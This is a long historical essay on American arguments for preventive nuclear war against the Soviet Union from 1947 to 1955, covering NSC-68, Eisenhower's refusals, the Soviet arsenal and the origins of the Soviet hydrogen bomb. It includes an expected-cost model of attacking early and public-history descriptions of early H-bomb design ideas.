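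Air Force thinkers tried to redefine aggression so that an American first strike would count as defense. General Orvil Anderson, the main author of an official 1947 study of the air war against Japan, wrote in it that an enemy commits an overt act of war when it builds a force intended for America's eventual destruction. By this definition, the Soviet Union could commit an act of war by building bombers.

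The idea reached Truman in an official report. After the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini, a board under Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, evaluated them for the Joint Chiefs. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) describes how the board, in its final report of December 1947, asked the country to revise its traditional view of aggression and to be ready to strike before an enemy could do significant damage. The Joint Chiefs bracketed these passages so that Truman would notice them, and told him that such a change was a political decision for him to make. James Forrestal, then secretary of defense, explained in a covering letter that Congress would have to define an "incipient attack" and make it the president's duty to order atomic retaliation to prevent one. Gentile thinks Forrestal used the word "retaliation," even though the strike would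 come before any enemy attack, to avoid fully endorsing the change.

The most quoted advocate is John von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician who had worked on the atomic bomb and helped found game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others decide. He is supposed to have said, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" and to have added that if someone proposed five o'clock, he would ask why not one o'clock.

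The evidence for these words is thin. They appear in *Passing of a Great Mind*, an obituary of von Neumann in Life magazine (Blair, 1957). Blair dated the remark to 1950 but did not say where von Neumann made it or who heard it. American Heritage misdates the Life article to 1950, which makes the quotation look like something he said to a reporter at the time. Blair's general description of von Neumann as one of the few scientists who favored preventive war is safer to rely on.

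Field credits von Neumann with a game-theoretic argument in which the confrontation is a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. Two rational and selfish players will therefore both attack. Since no such war happened, Field concludes that the leaders on both sides cannot have been rational and selfish in the theory's sense.

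A simpler explanation is that the game may not have been a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, attacking a peaceful opponent has to be better than leaving it alone. But even a selfish player may prefer peace if the opponent can retaliate with surviving bombs or overrun the attacker's allies with its army. So whether the game was a prisoner's dilemma depended on how much an American attack could achieve.

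### Matthews and Anderson speak in public

On 25 August 1950, two months into the Korean War, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said at the Boston Navy Yard that the United States should declare itself willing to pay any price for world peace, "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". He said the country would be the first "aggressor for peace". The State Department quickly disavowed the speech, but Truman kept Matthews in office until the following summer and then made him ambassador to Ireland.

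Anderson, by then the commandant of the Air War College, told an interviewer soon afterwards that if he got the order he could "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week". General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, suspended him and then removed him from the college.

Anderson had lectured on air strategy at the college since 1947 and had argued there that destroying an enemy's air power at its source was a form of defense. Vandenberg removed him only when he recommended war in public, against the official policy of containing the Soviet Union. On 2 September the strategist Bernard Brodie wrote to Anderson that the incident had presented his view to the nation more forcefully than would otherwise have been possible. Time reported that Truman had quieted officials but had not stopped the public from talking about preventive war.

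Both men spoke a year after Joe-1. Levy argues in *Preventive War* that a limited shift in power is most likely to provoke a preventive attack when it takes a rival past an important military threshold, above all the nuclear one. By that reasoning, the pressure for war should have been greatest before August 1949. The fighting in Korea probably explains why they spoke later, since it made a wider war seem close.

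### When an attack would pay

The case for preventive war depended on how likely a later war was and how much worse it would be than an immediate one. Let C1 be the losses from a war now, C2 the losses from a war later, when the Soviets have more bombs, and *p* the chance that the later war happens if the United States waits. Attacking brings losses of C1 for certain, while waiting brings losses of *p* × C2 on average. Attacking therefore leads to smaller losses on average only if *p* is greater than C1/C2.

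Suppose, using invented numbers, that a war now would do 20 units of harm and a war later 100. By this calculation, attacking now is better if the chance of a later war is above 20 per cent. Someone who puts the chance at 10 per cent should wait, even though the later war would be five times as bad. But someone who is certain that war is coming should attack even if a war now would do 99 units of harm. Blair reports that von Neumann said war with the Russians was "not a question of whether but when", and anyone who accepts that has accepted most of the case for attacking early.

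The figure of 20 assumes that the attack succeeds quickly. Suppose that a failed attack leads to a long war, with Western Europe occupied, at a cost of 80. The expected cost of a war now then depends on the chance of success:

| Chance that the attack succeeds | Expected cost of war now | Attack pays if the chance of later war is above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 20% |
| 75% | 35 | 35% |
| 50% | 50 | 50% |
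| 25% | 65 | 65% |
| 0% | 80 | 80% |

Even a successful attack might not remove the danger for good, because the losing country could rebuild. If a chance *q* of a later war remains after the attack, the United States suffers the losses C1 now and may still suffer C2 later. Attacking is then the better choice only if *p* minus *q* is greater than C1/C2. If C1 is 20 and C2 is 100, the attack must cut the chance of a later war by more than 20 percentage points, so a cut from 50 to 40 per cent is not enough.

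Hydrogen bombs seemed to strengthen the case for attack. If they raised the harm from a later war to 1,000 units, a 2 per cent chance of that war would be enough to justify a successful attack that did 20 units of harm. But nobody could tell a 1 per cent chance of war in the 1950s from a 3 per cent chance, so this calculation would give no usable answer.

The calculation also treats *p* as fixed, although a government can lower it by rearming or negotiating. The debate over NSC-68 was about how to do this. The calculation also leaves open whose losses count. In a 1950 war, Americans might have suffered relatively little and Western Europeans a great deal.

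### What bombing seventy cities would achieve

The Joint Chiefs had studied the chance of success before Joe-1. In October 1948 Forrestal asked them what the planned atomic offensive would do to the Soviet war effort, and they assigned the question to six officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the Air Force. The committee's report of 12 May 1949, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* by Harmon, Rice and colleagues, examined a plan to attack targets in seventy cities over about thirty days.

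The committee estimated that the attack would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. It might kill as many as 2.7 million of the 28 million people in the seventy cities and harm another 4 million. Damage to oil refineries would be especially severe, so all the Soviet armed forces would rapidly become critically short of fuel, and their ability to fight would then gradually decline.

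The offensive would not by itself make the Soviet government surrender or critically weaken its control of the people. Most people would take the bombing as proof that Soviet propaganda about foreign powers was true and become more willing to fight. The offensive would not seriously impair the Soviet army's ability to advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. The Soviets could recover from the industrial losses unless further attacks followed.

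The Joint Chiefs had told the committee to assume that all the bombs would reach their targets, and were separately studying how likely that was. In their comments that July, the Chiefs accepted the committee's general conclusions but cautioned that nobody could firmly predict the psychological effects.

The committee still favored using atomic bombs early in any war, because nothing else could damage the Soviet war effort so quickly. Gentile takes this as a sign that striking first and hard could be a credible way to fight. But the plan the committee examined, code-named Trojan, assumed that Soviet aggression had forced the war on the United States. Perkins describes Trojan as a surprise attack, which blurs the difference between using atomic bombs early in a war and starting one.

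The next emergency war plan, which the Joint Chiefs approved in December 1949, incorporated the Harmon committee's main finding. According to Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, the planners expected that bombing would not stop the Soviet offensives and that the Western allies would be too weak to hold Western Europe. The allies would try to keep Britain and North Africa and then fight their way back onto the continent, as they had in the Second World War.

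Anderson's "week" looks much too short compared with these plans. By June 1950 the United States had nearly 300 atomic bombs and more than 260 aircraft able to carry them, according to *Atomic Diplomacy during the Korean War* (Dingman, 1988). But none of those aircraft was based outside the continental United States, and the bomber command had too few forward bases and too little fuel overseas. Its planners thought they would need three months to bomb Moscow into submission.

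Anderson might have answered that he wanted to destroy only the Soviet atomic plants, not the cities. That would have delayed the growth of the Soviet arsenal, which was the purpose of a preventive war. But *Time* pointed out that bombers could hit the factories but not the finished bombs that the Soviets had hidden, and that the Red Army would take Western Europe while the two sides exchanged atomic blows. In the calculation, a war now would have been about as bad as a failed attack, and the Soviets would probably rebuild. Attacking could make sense only to someone who was nearly certain of a much worse war later.

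### How NSC-68 refused war and left an exception

In chapter IX, NSC-68 first objected to preventive war on military grounds, arguing that atomic attack alone would neither make the Soviet government surrender nor stop its army. It predicted a long struggle that would destroy the free institutions of Western Europe, which the war was supposed to protect.

NSC 68 also raised moral and political objections. Many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, and responsibility for one would be "morally corrosive". Western Europeans would be even more likely to doubt that the war was just, especially after a Soviet occupation. Even if the United States won, it would therefore struggle to build a stable international order. The paper added that the country was not prepared to use its atomic superiority to threaten the Soviet Union into agreements, which ruled out an ultimatum like Russell's.

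NSC 68 allowed a first strike only if it was "demonstrably in the nature of a counter-attack" to a Soviet blow that was already on its way or about to fall. It argued that landing the first blow was becoming more valuable with modern weapons, so the United States should be ready to strike with its full weight as soon as it was attacked and, "if possible, before the Soviet blow is actually delivered".

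This exception allows a preemptive attack, which a country starts because it believes the enemy is about to strike. A country fights a preventive war to head off a danger that may be years away. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the bomber force, strongly favored preemption but not preventive war, according to a review of Trevor Albertson's book *Winged Armageddon* in Strategic Studies Quarterly.

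In practice the distinction depends on the president having reliable evidence that an attack is coming within hours or days. American intelligence had just misjudged the date of the first Soviet bomb by years. Without such evidence, a president might order a preemptive strike against an attack that nobody had planned. The word "demonstrably" sets a high standard of proof, but the drafters did not say what evidence would meet it.

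Truman dismissed preventive war in his memoirs, writing, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile warns that Truman was reading later ideas about deterrence back into the 1940s, when the armed forces planned more for winning a war than for deterring one. Gentile's point about the planners is fair, but Truman never acted on the passages the Joint Chiefs had bracketed for him.

### Eisenhower considers it and refuses

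The question came up again under President Eisenhower. In the spring of 1953, a committee under James Doolittle, a retired Air Force general, recommended giving the Soviet Union two years to come to terms or risk a global atomic war. According to Field, Eisenhower considered and rejected the idea, and an Air Force study that August made a case similar to the committee's.

Eisenhower himself was not sure the United States could afford to wait. In September 1953 he wrote to John Foster Dulles, his secretary of state, that if the country had to stay ready for war indefinitely, the cost might drive it either to war or to some kind of dictatorship. He thought Americans would then have to ask whether they owed it to future generations to start a war at the most favorable moment. This reason for war does not depend on expecting a Soviet attack, because the country would bear the cost of staying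 ready even if war never came. Eisenhower soon found a cheaper way to wait by relying more heavily on atomic weapons.

In May 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs recommended that the government consider "deliberately precipitating war with the Soviet Union in the near future". Eisenhower refused again. That autumn he approved a national security paper that rejected "the concept of preventive war or acts intended to provoke war" for both the United States and its allies.

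By then, a war would have been far more destructive. American hydrogen bomb tests in the spring of 1954 had shown how much destruction a single weapon could cause, and the Soviets had also tested a thermonuclear weapon. Holloway recounts that Eisenhower told Soviet leaders at Geneva in July 1955 that, because of the prevailing winds, a major war would destroy the Northern Hemisphere. He told Americans afterwards that unlimited nuclear war "could be practically race suicide". If he was right, there was no longer anything to gain by starting a war early, because it would be as ruinous as a later one.

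The 1954 paper left open an exception for preemption. Eisenhower remained willing to use nuclear weapons first if a Soviet attack on Western Europe was imminent. The war plan his administration left John F. Kennedy in 1961 included an option to launch 3,423 weapons before the enemy struck. Field reports an official estimate that this would kill 285 million people in the Soviet Union and China.

### How seriously did the government take it?

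The historian Marc Trachtenberg made the fullest argument that preventive war was a serious option in a 1988–89 article on the "wasting asset". He found that such thinking was surprisingly widespread among officials and strategists until 1954. He also argued that the changing balance of power affected decisions even when nobody was proposing an attack. In his view, Truman's government avoided widening the Korean War in the winter of 1950–51 partly because it felt too weak for a general war. He argued that American leaders then became more willing to take risks as rearmament took effect.

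Field, drawing on Trachtenberg's work, concludes that the records show how close the country came to attacking. His own examples do not support so strong a claim. In them, officers and committees repeatedly raised the idea and two presidents turned it down each time, but none describes a president preparing to give the order.

*Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study for the Defense Department, goes too far when it says that preventive war "never got a serious hearing", which it attributes mainly to Americans' strong moral aversion to starting wars. The Joint Chiefs sent Truman a proposal to redefine aggression, NSC-68 discussed war as one of four options, and Eisenhower considered an ultimatum. Brodie later described supporters of preventive war as "a very small but earnest minority", which may fit the American public but understates their influence in the Air Force.

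Trachtenberg's broader claim about the balance of power is harder to judge, because Dingman, in the same journal issue, holds that the balance favored the United States throughout the Korean War and did not change fundamentally. Dingman also lists improvements, including jet bombers and new overseas bases, that could have made American leaders more confident by 1953. They may therefore have felt much stronger by then even if the balance had changed little.

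It is also hard to know how much the moral objection mattered by itself. NSC-68 treated it as reason enough to rule out an unprovoked attack. But the report had already concluded that an attack would fail to defeat the Soviet Union and would probably lose Western Europe, so Truman and his advisers did not have to decide whether to refuse a war they expected to win quickly.

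## What the Soviet record shows about the threat and the arms race

The people who argued over the Super, rearmament and war disagreed about how soon Stalin's bombs could do the United States serious harm. They also disagreed about whether American weapons programs were driving the Soviet ones, in which case restraint in Washington might have led to restraint in Moscow. None of them could check either point, but since the 1990s, Russian documents and the recollections of Soviet weapons designers have settled much of the first question and part of the second.

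### How many bombs Stalin had

NSC-68 treated mid-1954 as critical because it projected that the Soviet Union would have 200 atomic bombs by then. The CIA's *Estimate of the Effects of the Soviet Possession of the Atomic Bomb*, issued on 6 April 1950, the day before Nitze's team sent NSC-68 to Truman, gave a range of 120 to 200 bombs for mid-1954. NSC-68 used only the top figure. The CIA's analysts warned that nobody could make a well-founded estimate for any date after 1953, and their range for 1954 assumed that the Soviets might enlarge their bomb plants by about half after 1952.

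The table compares these projections with later estimates. The American counts come from the *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002* by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. The Soviet counts are the standard estimates by the analysts Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which uses their work in its charts, warns that all such figures are estimates.

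| Year | Soviet bombs, as the CIA projected for mid-year | Soviet bombs, later estimate | American bombs, later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | – | 1 | 235 |
| 1950 | 10–20 | 5 | 369 |
| 1951 | 25–45 | 25 | 640 |
| 1952 | 45–90 | 50 | 1,005 |
| 1953 | 70–135 | 120 | 1,436 |
| 1954 | 120–200 | 150 | 2,063 |
| 1955 | 200 by the end of the year | 200 | 3,057 |

The CIA had missed the date of the first Soviet bomb by years, but it predicted the arsenal's growth fairly well. It overestimated the number of bombs for 1950 by at least two to one, but later estimates of the stockpile for 1951 to 1954 all fall within its ranges. By those later estimates, the Soviet Union reached 200 bombs about a year after NSC-68's critical date.

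The Soviet figures for the first years may still be too high. Holloway found that the Soviet Union did not have enough plutonium for a second bomb until 1 November 1949, or for a third until 28 December. Burr writes that the Soviets had only a handful of deliverable weapons by the end of 1951 and began producing them in quantity in 1953. The estimate of 25 for 1951 may therefore include bombs that the Soviets could not have delivered.

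When Matthews and Anderson called for war in the summer of 1950, Stalin probably had about five bombs. Supporters of preventive war were right that the Soviet arsenal was still small, and it was smaller than they knew. But their plan would still have failed, because the Soviet army did not need atomic bombs to invade Western Europe, and the Harmon committee had doubted that bombing would stop it.

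The table also shows that the American lead grew every year in absolute numbers, from 234 bombs to more than 2,800, which complicates the idea that it was a wasting asset. The ratio of American to Soviet bombs fell from about 74 to one in 1950 to 12 to one in 1953, and then rose slightly. But the United States was losing its safety from retaliation, which depended on how many Soviet bombs could reach American targets.

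### What Soviet bombers could reach

In October 1949 Air Force intelligence estimated that the Soviets could already bomb the north-western United States and fly home using the Tu-4, a copy of the American B-29. Crews attacking the industrial and military centers farther east would have to fly one way until the Soviets learned to refuel bombers in the air. Burr comments that the estimate had little to do with the actual situation. That month, the Soviets had already used up their only bomb and did not yet have the plutonium for another.

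The range problem lasted longer than the shortage of bombs. According to Dingman, in June 1950 the Soviet Union could strike the United States only by one-way flights or by smuggling bombs into American harbors on merchant ships. The CIA thought bombs hidden in ships would do limited damage compared with a large air attack. It took one-way flights more seriously and assumed the Soviets could find crews willing to make them. That assumption was reasonable for a single surprise attack, in which a government might accept losing every bomber, but not for a long campaign.

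Even so, the CIA's analysts doubted that the Tu-4, a Soviet copy of the B-29, could get past an alert American defense. American officers were arguing over whether the B-36, a much larger bomber, could get through Soviet defenses, and the analysts wrote that there was even more reason to doubt the Tu-4. They also admitted that nobody in Washington had yet made a realistic estimate of how many Soviet bombs would arrive.

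Britain was far more exposed than the United States. It lay within easy range of the Tu-4, and the American war plan depended on British airfields. The CIA expected the Soviets to save their few bombs for major targets in the United States, Britain and possibly Japan. NSC-68's warning about the British bases was therefore more realistic in the early 1950s than its warning about American cities.

Even a small attack that got through would have been terrible. The American armed forces estimated that 10 to 50 bombs on target would cause more than a million casualties, destroy the headquarters of the federal government, and delay or reduce the American atomic counterattack. They thought 50 to 125 would prevent an immediate counterattack, and that up to 200 might cause more than ten million casualties and leave the country unable to wage offensive war.

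These figures are for bombs that reach their targets, and NSC-68 assumed that 40 to 60 per cent would. At that rate the Soviet Union would have needed about 330 to 500 bombs to deliver 200, more than it had in 1955. With enough suitable bombers, it could have delivered about 100 that year, the number in the attack NSC-68 described for 1954.

Soviet aircraft did improve. In November 1955 a Tu-16 jet bomber dropped the first true Soviet superbomb over the test site. Restricted Data's *Sakharov's turning point* (2014) recounts that clouds covered the target on the first attempt and the crew had to turn back with the bomb on board. But the Tu-16 was a medium-range aircraft, and bombers designed to attack the United States were only then entering service. NSC-68's estimate of the number of Soviet bombs was roughly right, but its date for when the Soviets could deliver them was too early.

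### What the CIA expected Stalin to do

The CIA did not think Stalin intended to start a war with the United States. Its analysts argued that communist doctrine taught him to expect capitalism to collapse by itself. They also argued that open conquest would unite other countries against him and discredit the revolution he claimed to lead. They expected him to use his army mainly to protect the Soviet Union and intimidate its neighbors.

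The analysts took the atomic bomb seriously as a reason why Stalin might change his mind. But they thought that before ordering a surprise attack, he would probably want to be virtually certain of achieving surprise and preventing effective retaliation, and to have a better bomber than the Tu-4. He had a particular reason to fear retaliation, because his government ran everything from Moscow and might fall apart if bombs destroyed the city. The analysts predicted that the bomb would probably not change Soviet policy before the end of 1950.

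Of the other intelligence staffs, only the AEC's agreed. The State Department's staff replied that a lack of evidence that Stalin planned to attack was not evidence that he had no such plan. Army intelligence wanted the paper withdrawn because it played down the threat. Air Force intelligence called it dangerous as a basis for policy and said that the United States was "at war right now". Navy intelligence dismissed the idea that a major war might start through miscalculation and thought any such war would be planned.

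Eleven weeks later North Korea invaded the South. The invasion counts against the CIA's view of Stalin as patient, and he had agreed to support it more than two months before the paper appeared. But the analysts had also written that he might use force locally where he did not expect war with the United States. They thought the main danger was that he would misjudge the American reaction to a series of small aggressions. That is a fair description of what happened in Korea, and it makes the Navy's objection look worse than the CIA's forecast.

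The State Department's point about missing evidence was sound in 1950. The evidence that has come out since supports the CIA's view, though Holloway calls it fragmentary. Soviet planners seem to have pictured a future war much as the Americans did. They expected an American atomic air offensive that would fail to defeat them, and they planned large land offensives to drive the Western powers out of Europe and the Middle East. They did not think the atomic bomb could win a world war by itself. These plans look like preparation for a very destructive war, but they do not resemble the surprise attack on American cities that NSC-68 warned of.

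### Stalin, the bomb and Korea

The strongest evidence that Joe-1 made the world more dangerous comes from Korea. Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, had been asking for Soviet support for an invasion. On 24 September 1949, the day after Truman announced the Soviet test, the Soviet Politburo told him not to attack because North Korea was not ready militarily or politically. On 30 January 1950, Stalin let Kim know he was willing to help.

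Burr concludes that having the bomb emboldened Stalin. He relies on the Russian writer Evgueni Bajanov, who says Stalin had become more confident of the communist bloc's strength. Holloway thinks the Chinese revolution was more important. When Kim visited Moscow in March and April 1950, Stalin told him that the Chinese communists could now give more attention to Korea. Holloway adds that Stalin cannot have thought the nuclear balance had changed much, since he had so few bombs.

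The dates support Holloway's explanation. The Soviet Union had already tested a bomb successfully when the Politburo turned Kim down, so the bomb was not enough to change Stalin's mind. Between the refusal and the agreement, Mao proclaimed the People's Republic and came to Moscow to negotiate an alliance. But the two explanations are compatible. Stalin had kept the test secret and was probably stunned when Truman revealed it. He may have needed some months to see how other governments would react. The "strength of the bloc" could also include both a Chinese ally and a bomb.

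The Soviet bomb may have mattered more in Beijing. When American and allied forces advanced into North Korea that autumn, Chinese leaders argued over whether to enter the war. Opponents feared that the United States would use atomic bombs. Supporters replied that China's alliance with the Soviet Union, which now had the bomb, would deter the Americans. Stalin encouraged Mao by telling him that the Americans were not ready for a big war and that China and the Soviet Union together were stronger than the United States and Britain.

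The alarm of 1950 therefore had some basis. NSC-68 had predicted that Soviet bombs would weaken the American threat of total war and make limited aggression more tempting. Something like that probably happened within months, even though the Soviet Union could hardly have used its bombs against the United States. The first change was in how safe communist governments felt, and their confidence grew faster than the Soviet arsenal.

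The American monopoly had not made Stalin easy to coerce either. Holloway finds that it made him more cautious but also less willing to compromise, because he was afraid of looking weak. At a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945, the Americans hoped the bomb would make the Soviets more accommodating, but the Soviets were stubborn. Stalin never faced an ultimatum like Russell's, so we can't know how he would have answered, but his behavior in London suggests that Russell was right in 1948 to lose confidence that the Soviets would give way.

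### How the Soviet hydrogen bomb began

The Soviet fission program was a reaction to the American one. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York's (1995) summary of Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb*, Soviet leaders knew a good deal about the American wartime project but felt no urgency to match it. Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, even doubted what his own spies told him. The bombing of Hiroshima changed this. Two weeks later, on 20 August 1945, Stalin put Beria in charge of a special committee, and the small Soviet effort became a crash program.

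The origins of the Soviet hydrogen bomb are more complicated. The fullest account is by German Goncharov, a weapons physicist who used an archive of high-level papers closed to foreign scholars. His *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* traces Soviet interest to September 1945, when the physicist Yakov Frenkel wrote to Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the atomic project, and suggested using a fission bomb to fuse light nuclei. Frenkel did not know that Kurchatov already had spy reports of American work on the same idea.

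In November a Soviet physicist working for Beria went to Copenhagen to question the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who had recently returned from the United States. Bohr said he believed a superbomb made from a new substance was "unreal". His answer did not convince the directors of the Soviet project, but it strengthened their view that they should concentrate on the fission bomb for the time being. A small group under the physicist Yakov Zeldovich began theoretical work on fusion in June 1946.

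The decisive push came on 13 March 1948, when Klaus Fuchs met a Soviet agent in London and handed over a detailed description of the American design for the Super. The Ministry of State Security sent a translation to Stalin, Beria and the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. They saw it as evidence that the Americans might be making major advances. On 10 June the Soviet government ordered its weapons laboratory to find out whether a hydrogen bomb was possible. It also created a second group to help, led by the physicist Igor Tamm, with Andrei Sakharov as a junior member.

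This was almost twenty months before Truman's decision. Strauss and the Joint Chiefs were right to assume in 1949 that the Soviets were already working on a hydrogen bomb. But in 1948 the American program that alarmed Moscow consisted mostly of slow theoretical studies of a design that would not work. Stalin's government began its hydrogen bomb program partly because it overestimated the American one. Truman's advisers later made a similar inference about the Soviets, with no intelligence to support it. Holloway writes in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that the United States had no information about the Soviet fusion program until the Soviets tested a hydrogen bomb in August 1953.

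Soviet physicists soon had ideas of their own. In the autumn of 1948 Sakharov proposed surrounding a fission bomb with alternating layers of fusion fuel and ordinary uranium, a design his colleagues called the Layer Cake. The explosion would heat the layers, and the expanding uranium would compress the lighter fusion fuel, making it burn better. Neutrons from the fusion would then split the uranium and release more energy. Teller had thought of a similar arrangement, but Sakharov reached his independently.

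Another member of Tamm's group, Vitaly Ginzburg, proposed lithium-6 deuteride as the fuel. It is a solid, and lithium-6 produces tritium when it absorbs a neutron, so the bomb could make much of its tritium as it exploded. At the time, the American program expected to make large amounts of tritium in reactors.

Soviet secrecy slowed the work. Ginzburg did not know how readily deuterium and tritium fuse, although Soviet spies had obtained the figures. In March 1949 the laboratory's chief designer asked Beria to let Tamm see them. Officials refused to show Tamm the intelligence papers, because that would let "extra" people know about them, but on 27 April they sent him the numbers without naming their source. An American journal had published similar figures twelve days earlier. Ginzburg found that the reaction was many tens of times more likely than he had assumed, and on 23 August, six days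 before Joe-1, he reported that his fuel looked far better than before.

American work, or what Soviet leaders believed about it, helped start the Soviet program and then sped it up. Holloway finds that Truman's announcement, the Mike test of 1952 and the Bravo test of 1954 each made the Soviet effort more urgent. Soon after the announcement, the Soviet government ordered work toward a full-scale Layer Cake, to be finished in 1954. By 1949, though, Soviet physicists had their own design and their government wanted it, regardless of what Truman did next.

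### Who was ahead

The two countries tested their main fusion devices in this order:

| Date | Test | Yield | What it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1951 | George (US) | 225 kilotons, mostly from fission | A large fission bomb that ignited a little fusion fuel |
| May 1951 | Item (US) | About 45 kilotons | The first boosted fission bomb |
| 1 November 1952 | Mike (US) | 10 megatons | The first true superbomb, using liquid deuterium |
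| 12 August 1953 | Joe-4 (USSR) | About 400 kilotons | The Layer Cake, using lithium deuteride |
| 1 March 1954 | Bravo (US) | 15 megatons | A superbomb using lithium deuteride, adaptable for aircraft |
| November 1955 | RDS-37 (USSR) | About 1.6 megatons | The first true Soviet superbomb |

The Nuclear Weapon Archive gives Joe-1's yield as 22 kilotons. Joe-4 was about 18 times as powerful, and Mike more than 400 times.

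The United States led the Soviet Union by three years in true superbombs, though the race looked very close because Joe-4 came less than ten months after Mike. Joe-4 was the first device anywhere to use lithium deuteride, and the Soviets could probably have turned it into a practical weapon quite easily. But it needed a large amount of fission material to burn a fairly small amount of fusion fuel, and it did not offer the almost unlimited power of the Super. The two countries were closer in ideas than in weapons. Goncharov concludes that in 1950 the Soviet Union had as great a stock of ideas for nuclear weapons as the United States.

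In 1952 Hans Bethe and Teller, two of the leading American physicists, argued about how much Fuchs had given away. Bethe wrote to Gordon Dean, who had succeeded Lilienthal as chairman of the AEC, that every important point of the early American program had turned out to be wrong, so Soviet physicists who followed it would fail too. Teller replied that the Soviets might be well ahead. He worried that Fuchs had told them about radiation implosion, the use of radiation from a fission bomb to compress other material. This was central to the design that Teller and Ulam had since worked out.

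Teller was right about what Fuchs had passed on, although Fuchs denied it to the FBI, and Bethe was right about its value. Soviet physicists did not see what radiation implosion could do, just as Teller and Ulam had not before 1951. They kept trying to make the old American design work until early 1954, and only then arrived at an equivalent of the better Teller–Ulam design, which Los Alamos had found about three years earlier. The stolen papers gave the Soviet program its start, but they also kept some of its best physicists working on a bad design.

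### Could the United States have waited?

York reconstructs what might have happened if the United States had started a crash program only after Joe-4, and he gives two main versions. In the "worst plausible" one, the Soviet dates are the real ones, and the two countries test superbombs within months of each other. In the "most probable" one, the first Soviet superbomb does not come until 1957 or 1958, and the United States keeps a substantial lead.

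*The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* argues for the longer Soviet delay because Mike helped the Soviets in two ways. The test showed them that a much better design existed, and its radioactive debris may have given them clues to how that design worked. Without Mike, the paper argues, they would probably have been satisfied with bombs like Joe-4 for some years.

York's "most probable" world now looks less probable than he thought. Documents that came out after he wrote weaken the second part of his argument. Holloway reports, from Goncharov's evidence, that Soviet designers learned nothing of interest from the Mike test. The first part still holds, since Mike did make the Soviet effort more urgent, but nobody can say by how much. Soviet physicists turned to the new design when they gave up on the old one, and they might have done that without Mike.

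York's main conclusion does not depend on it. Even with the real Soviet dates, the United States had about fifteen fission bombs for every Soviet one by 1955, and it could also build King, which was slightly more powerful than Joe-4. It is hard to see how Stalin or his successors could have used a few months' lead in superbombs to defeat the United States. York's dates show that the country almost certainly would have had time to catch up if it had waited for a Soviet test, contrary to what Strauss believed.

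McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, accepted this argument in The New York Review of Books in 1982 but thought that York had left out politics. He wrote that a president who stayed out of the race could not have avoided the heaviest political damage if the Soviets had then appeared to break through. That seems right, given how Congress had reacted to Joe-1. It is a reason why Truman could not easily have waited, but it does not weaken York's military argument. The political damage could also have had military effects if allies had reacted to Joe-4 with the loss of confidence that Gordon Dean had predicted in 1949.

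### Would Stalin have held back?

York also suggested that without an American program, the ideas behind the superbomb might have come late enough for Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev to reach an agreement, since they were more interested in arms control than Truman and Stalin. He put the chance well below even but thought the benefit large enough to justify some risk.

Sakharov, the best-placed witness on the Soviet side, rejected the idea that American restraint would have influenced Stalin. He wrote in his memoirs that by the time he joined Tamm's group in 1948, Stalin and Beria understood what the hydrogen bomb could do, and nothing would have persuaded them to give it up. He believed that if the Americans had stopped work, the two men would have suspected a trick or seen weakness, and pressed on in either case. He also dismissed Fermi and Rabi's proposal for an agreement. Holloway came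 to a similar view after studying the archives. According to a short notice of his book in Amok Dispatch, he doubts that a change in American policy would have brought a matching Soviet one, given Stalin's "malevolent and suspicious personality".

Sakharov was a young physicist in 1948 and did not take part in Stalin's decisions, so his account of the leaders' thinking is partly inference. But it fits what they did. They did not believe Bohr when he told them the superbomb was unreal, and they ordered work on the hydrogen bomb before they had tested a fission bomb. The GAC majority had not expected an American program to deter the Russians, and American abstention seems equally unlikely to have deterred them.

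The documents therefore show that the Soviet thermonuclear program was already under way when Truman made his decision, so his decision did not start the race. Based on the same evidence, Stalin is very unlikely to have followed an American example of restraint. The documents cannot show how he would have answered a formal offer of a ban that both sides could verify, because no American government made him one. Bundy notes that neither government ever raised the subject with the other.

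### The last chance for a ban

Bundy thought Truman had made the right choice between the two options his advisers gave him, which were to build the bomb or to renounce it alone. In his view, the real missed opportunity was a third option that they should have offered. The United States could have proposed to the Soviet Union that neither country conduct a fusion explosion large enough to send debris into the international atmosphere, while both continued theoretical work. Fermi and Rabi had come close to this idea in October 1949, but nobody asked them to develop it, and they did not press it.

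Such a ban had to come before the first successful test, because no agreement could take away the knowledge of how to build the weapon once a country had it. For this reason, Vannevar Bush tried in early 1952 to get the Mike test, due that autumn, postponed. The State Department's panel of consultants on disarmament, which Oppenheimer chaired and Bush belonged to, also favored delay. Because the plans were secret, Bush argued his case privately, taking it as high as Acheson.

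Acheson would not try to stop a program that by then had a promising design and strong political support, and Bundy thinks he was almost certainly right that nobody could have stopped it. Nobody asked Truman to postpone the test for the sake of a ban. He rejected a separate suggestion to wait until after the presidential election on 4 November because he thought that would let politics interfere with national security, and Mike was exploded three days before the vote.

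Monitoring was the strongest part of the proposal. A multi-megaton explosion was impossible to hide, and in 1949 American aircraft had picked up debris from a 22-kiloton bomb. Joe-4 was a harder case because it was smaller and its yield came mostly from fission, but York writes that the United States knew at once that it was partly thermonuclear. Bundy could also point to the 1963 treaty banning atmospheric tests, which had lasted nearly twenty years without inspectors. A ban on large fusion tests would probably have been enforceable in the limited sense that neither side could have broken it in secret.

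It would still have shared the weakness of Fermi and Rabi's pledge, that a country could do most of the work before a test revealed it. A ban on every fusion reaction in 1950 would have stopped the booster test that the GAC wanted. A ban that allowed boosters would have had to distinguish a boosted bomb from a small hydrogen bomb like the Layer Cake.

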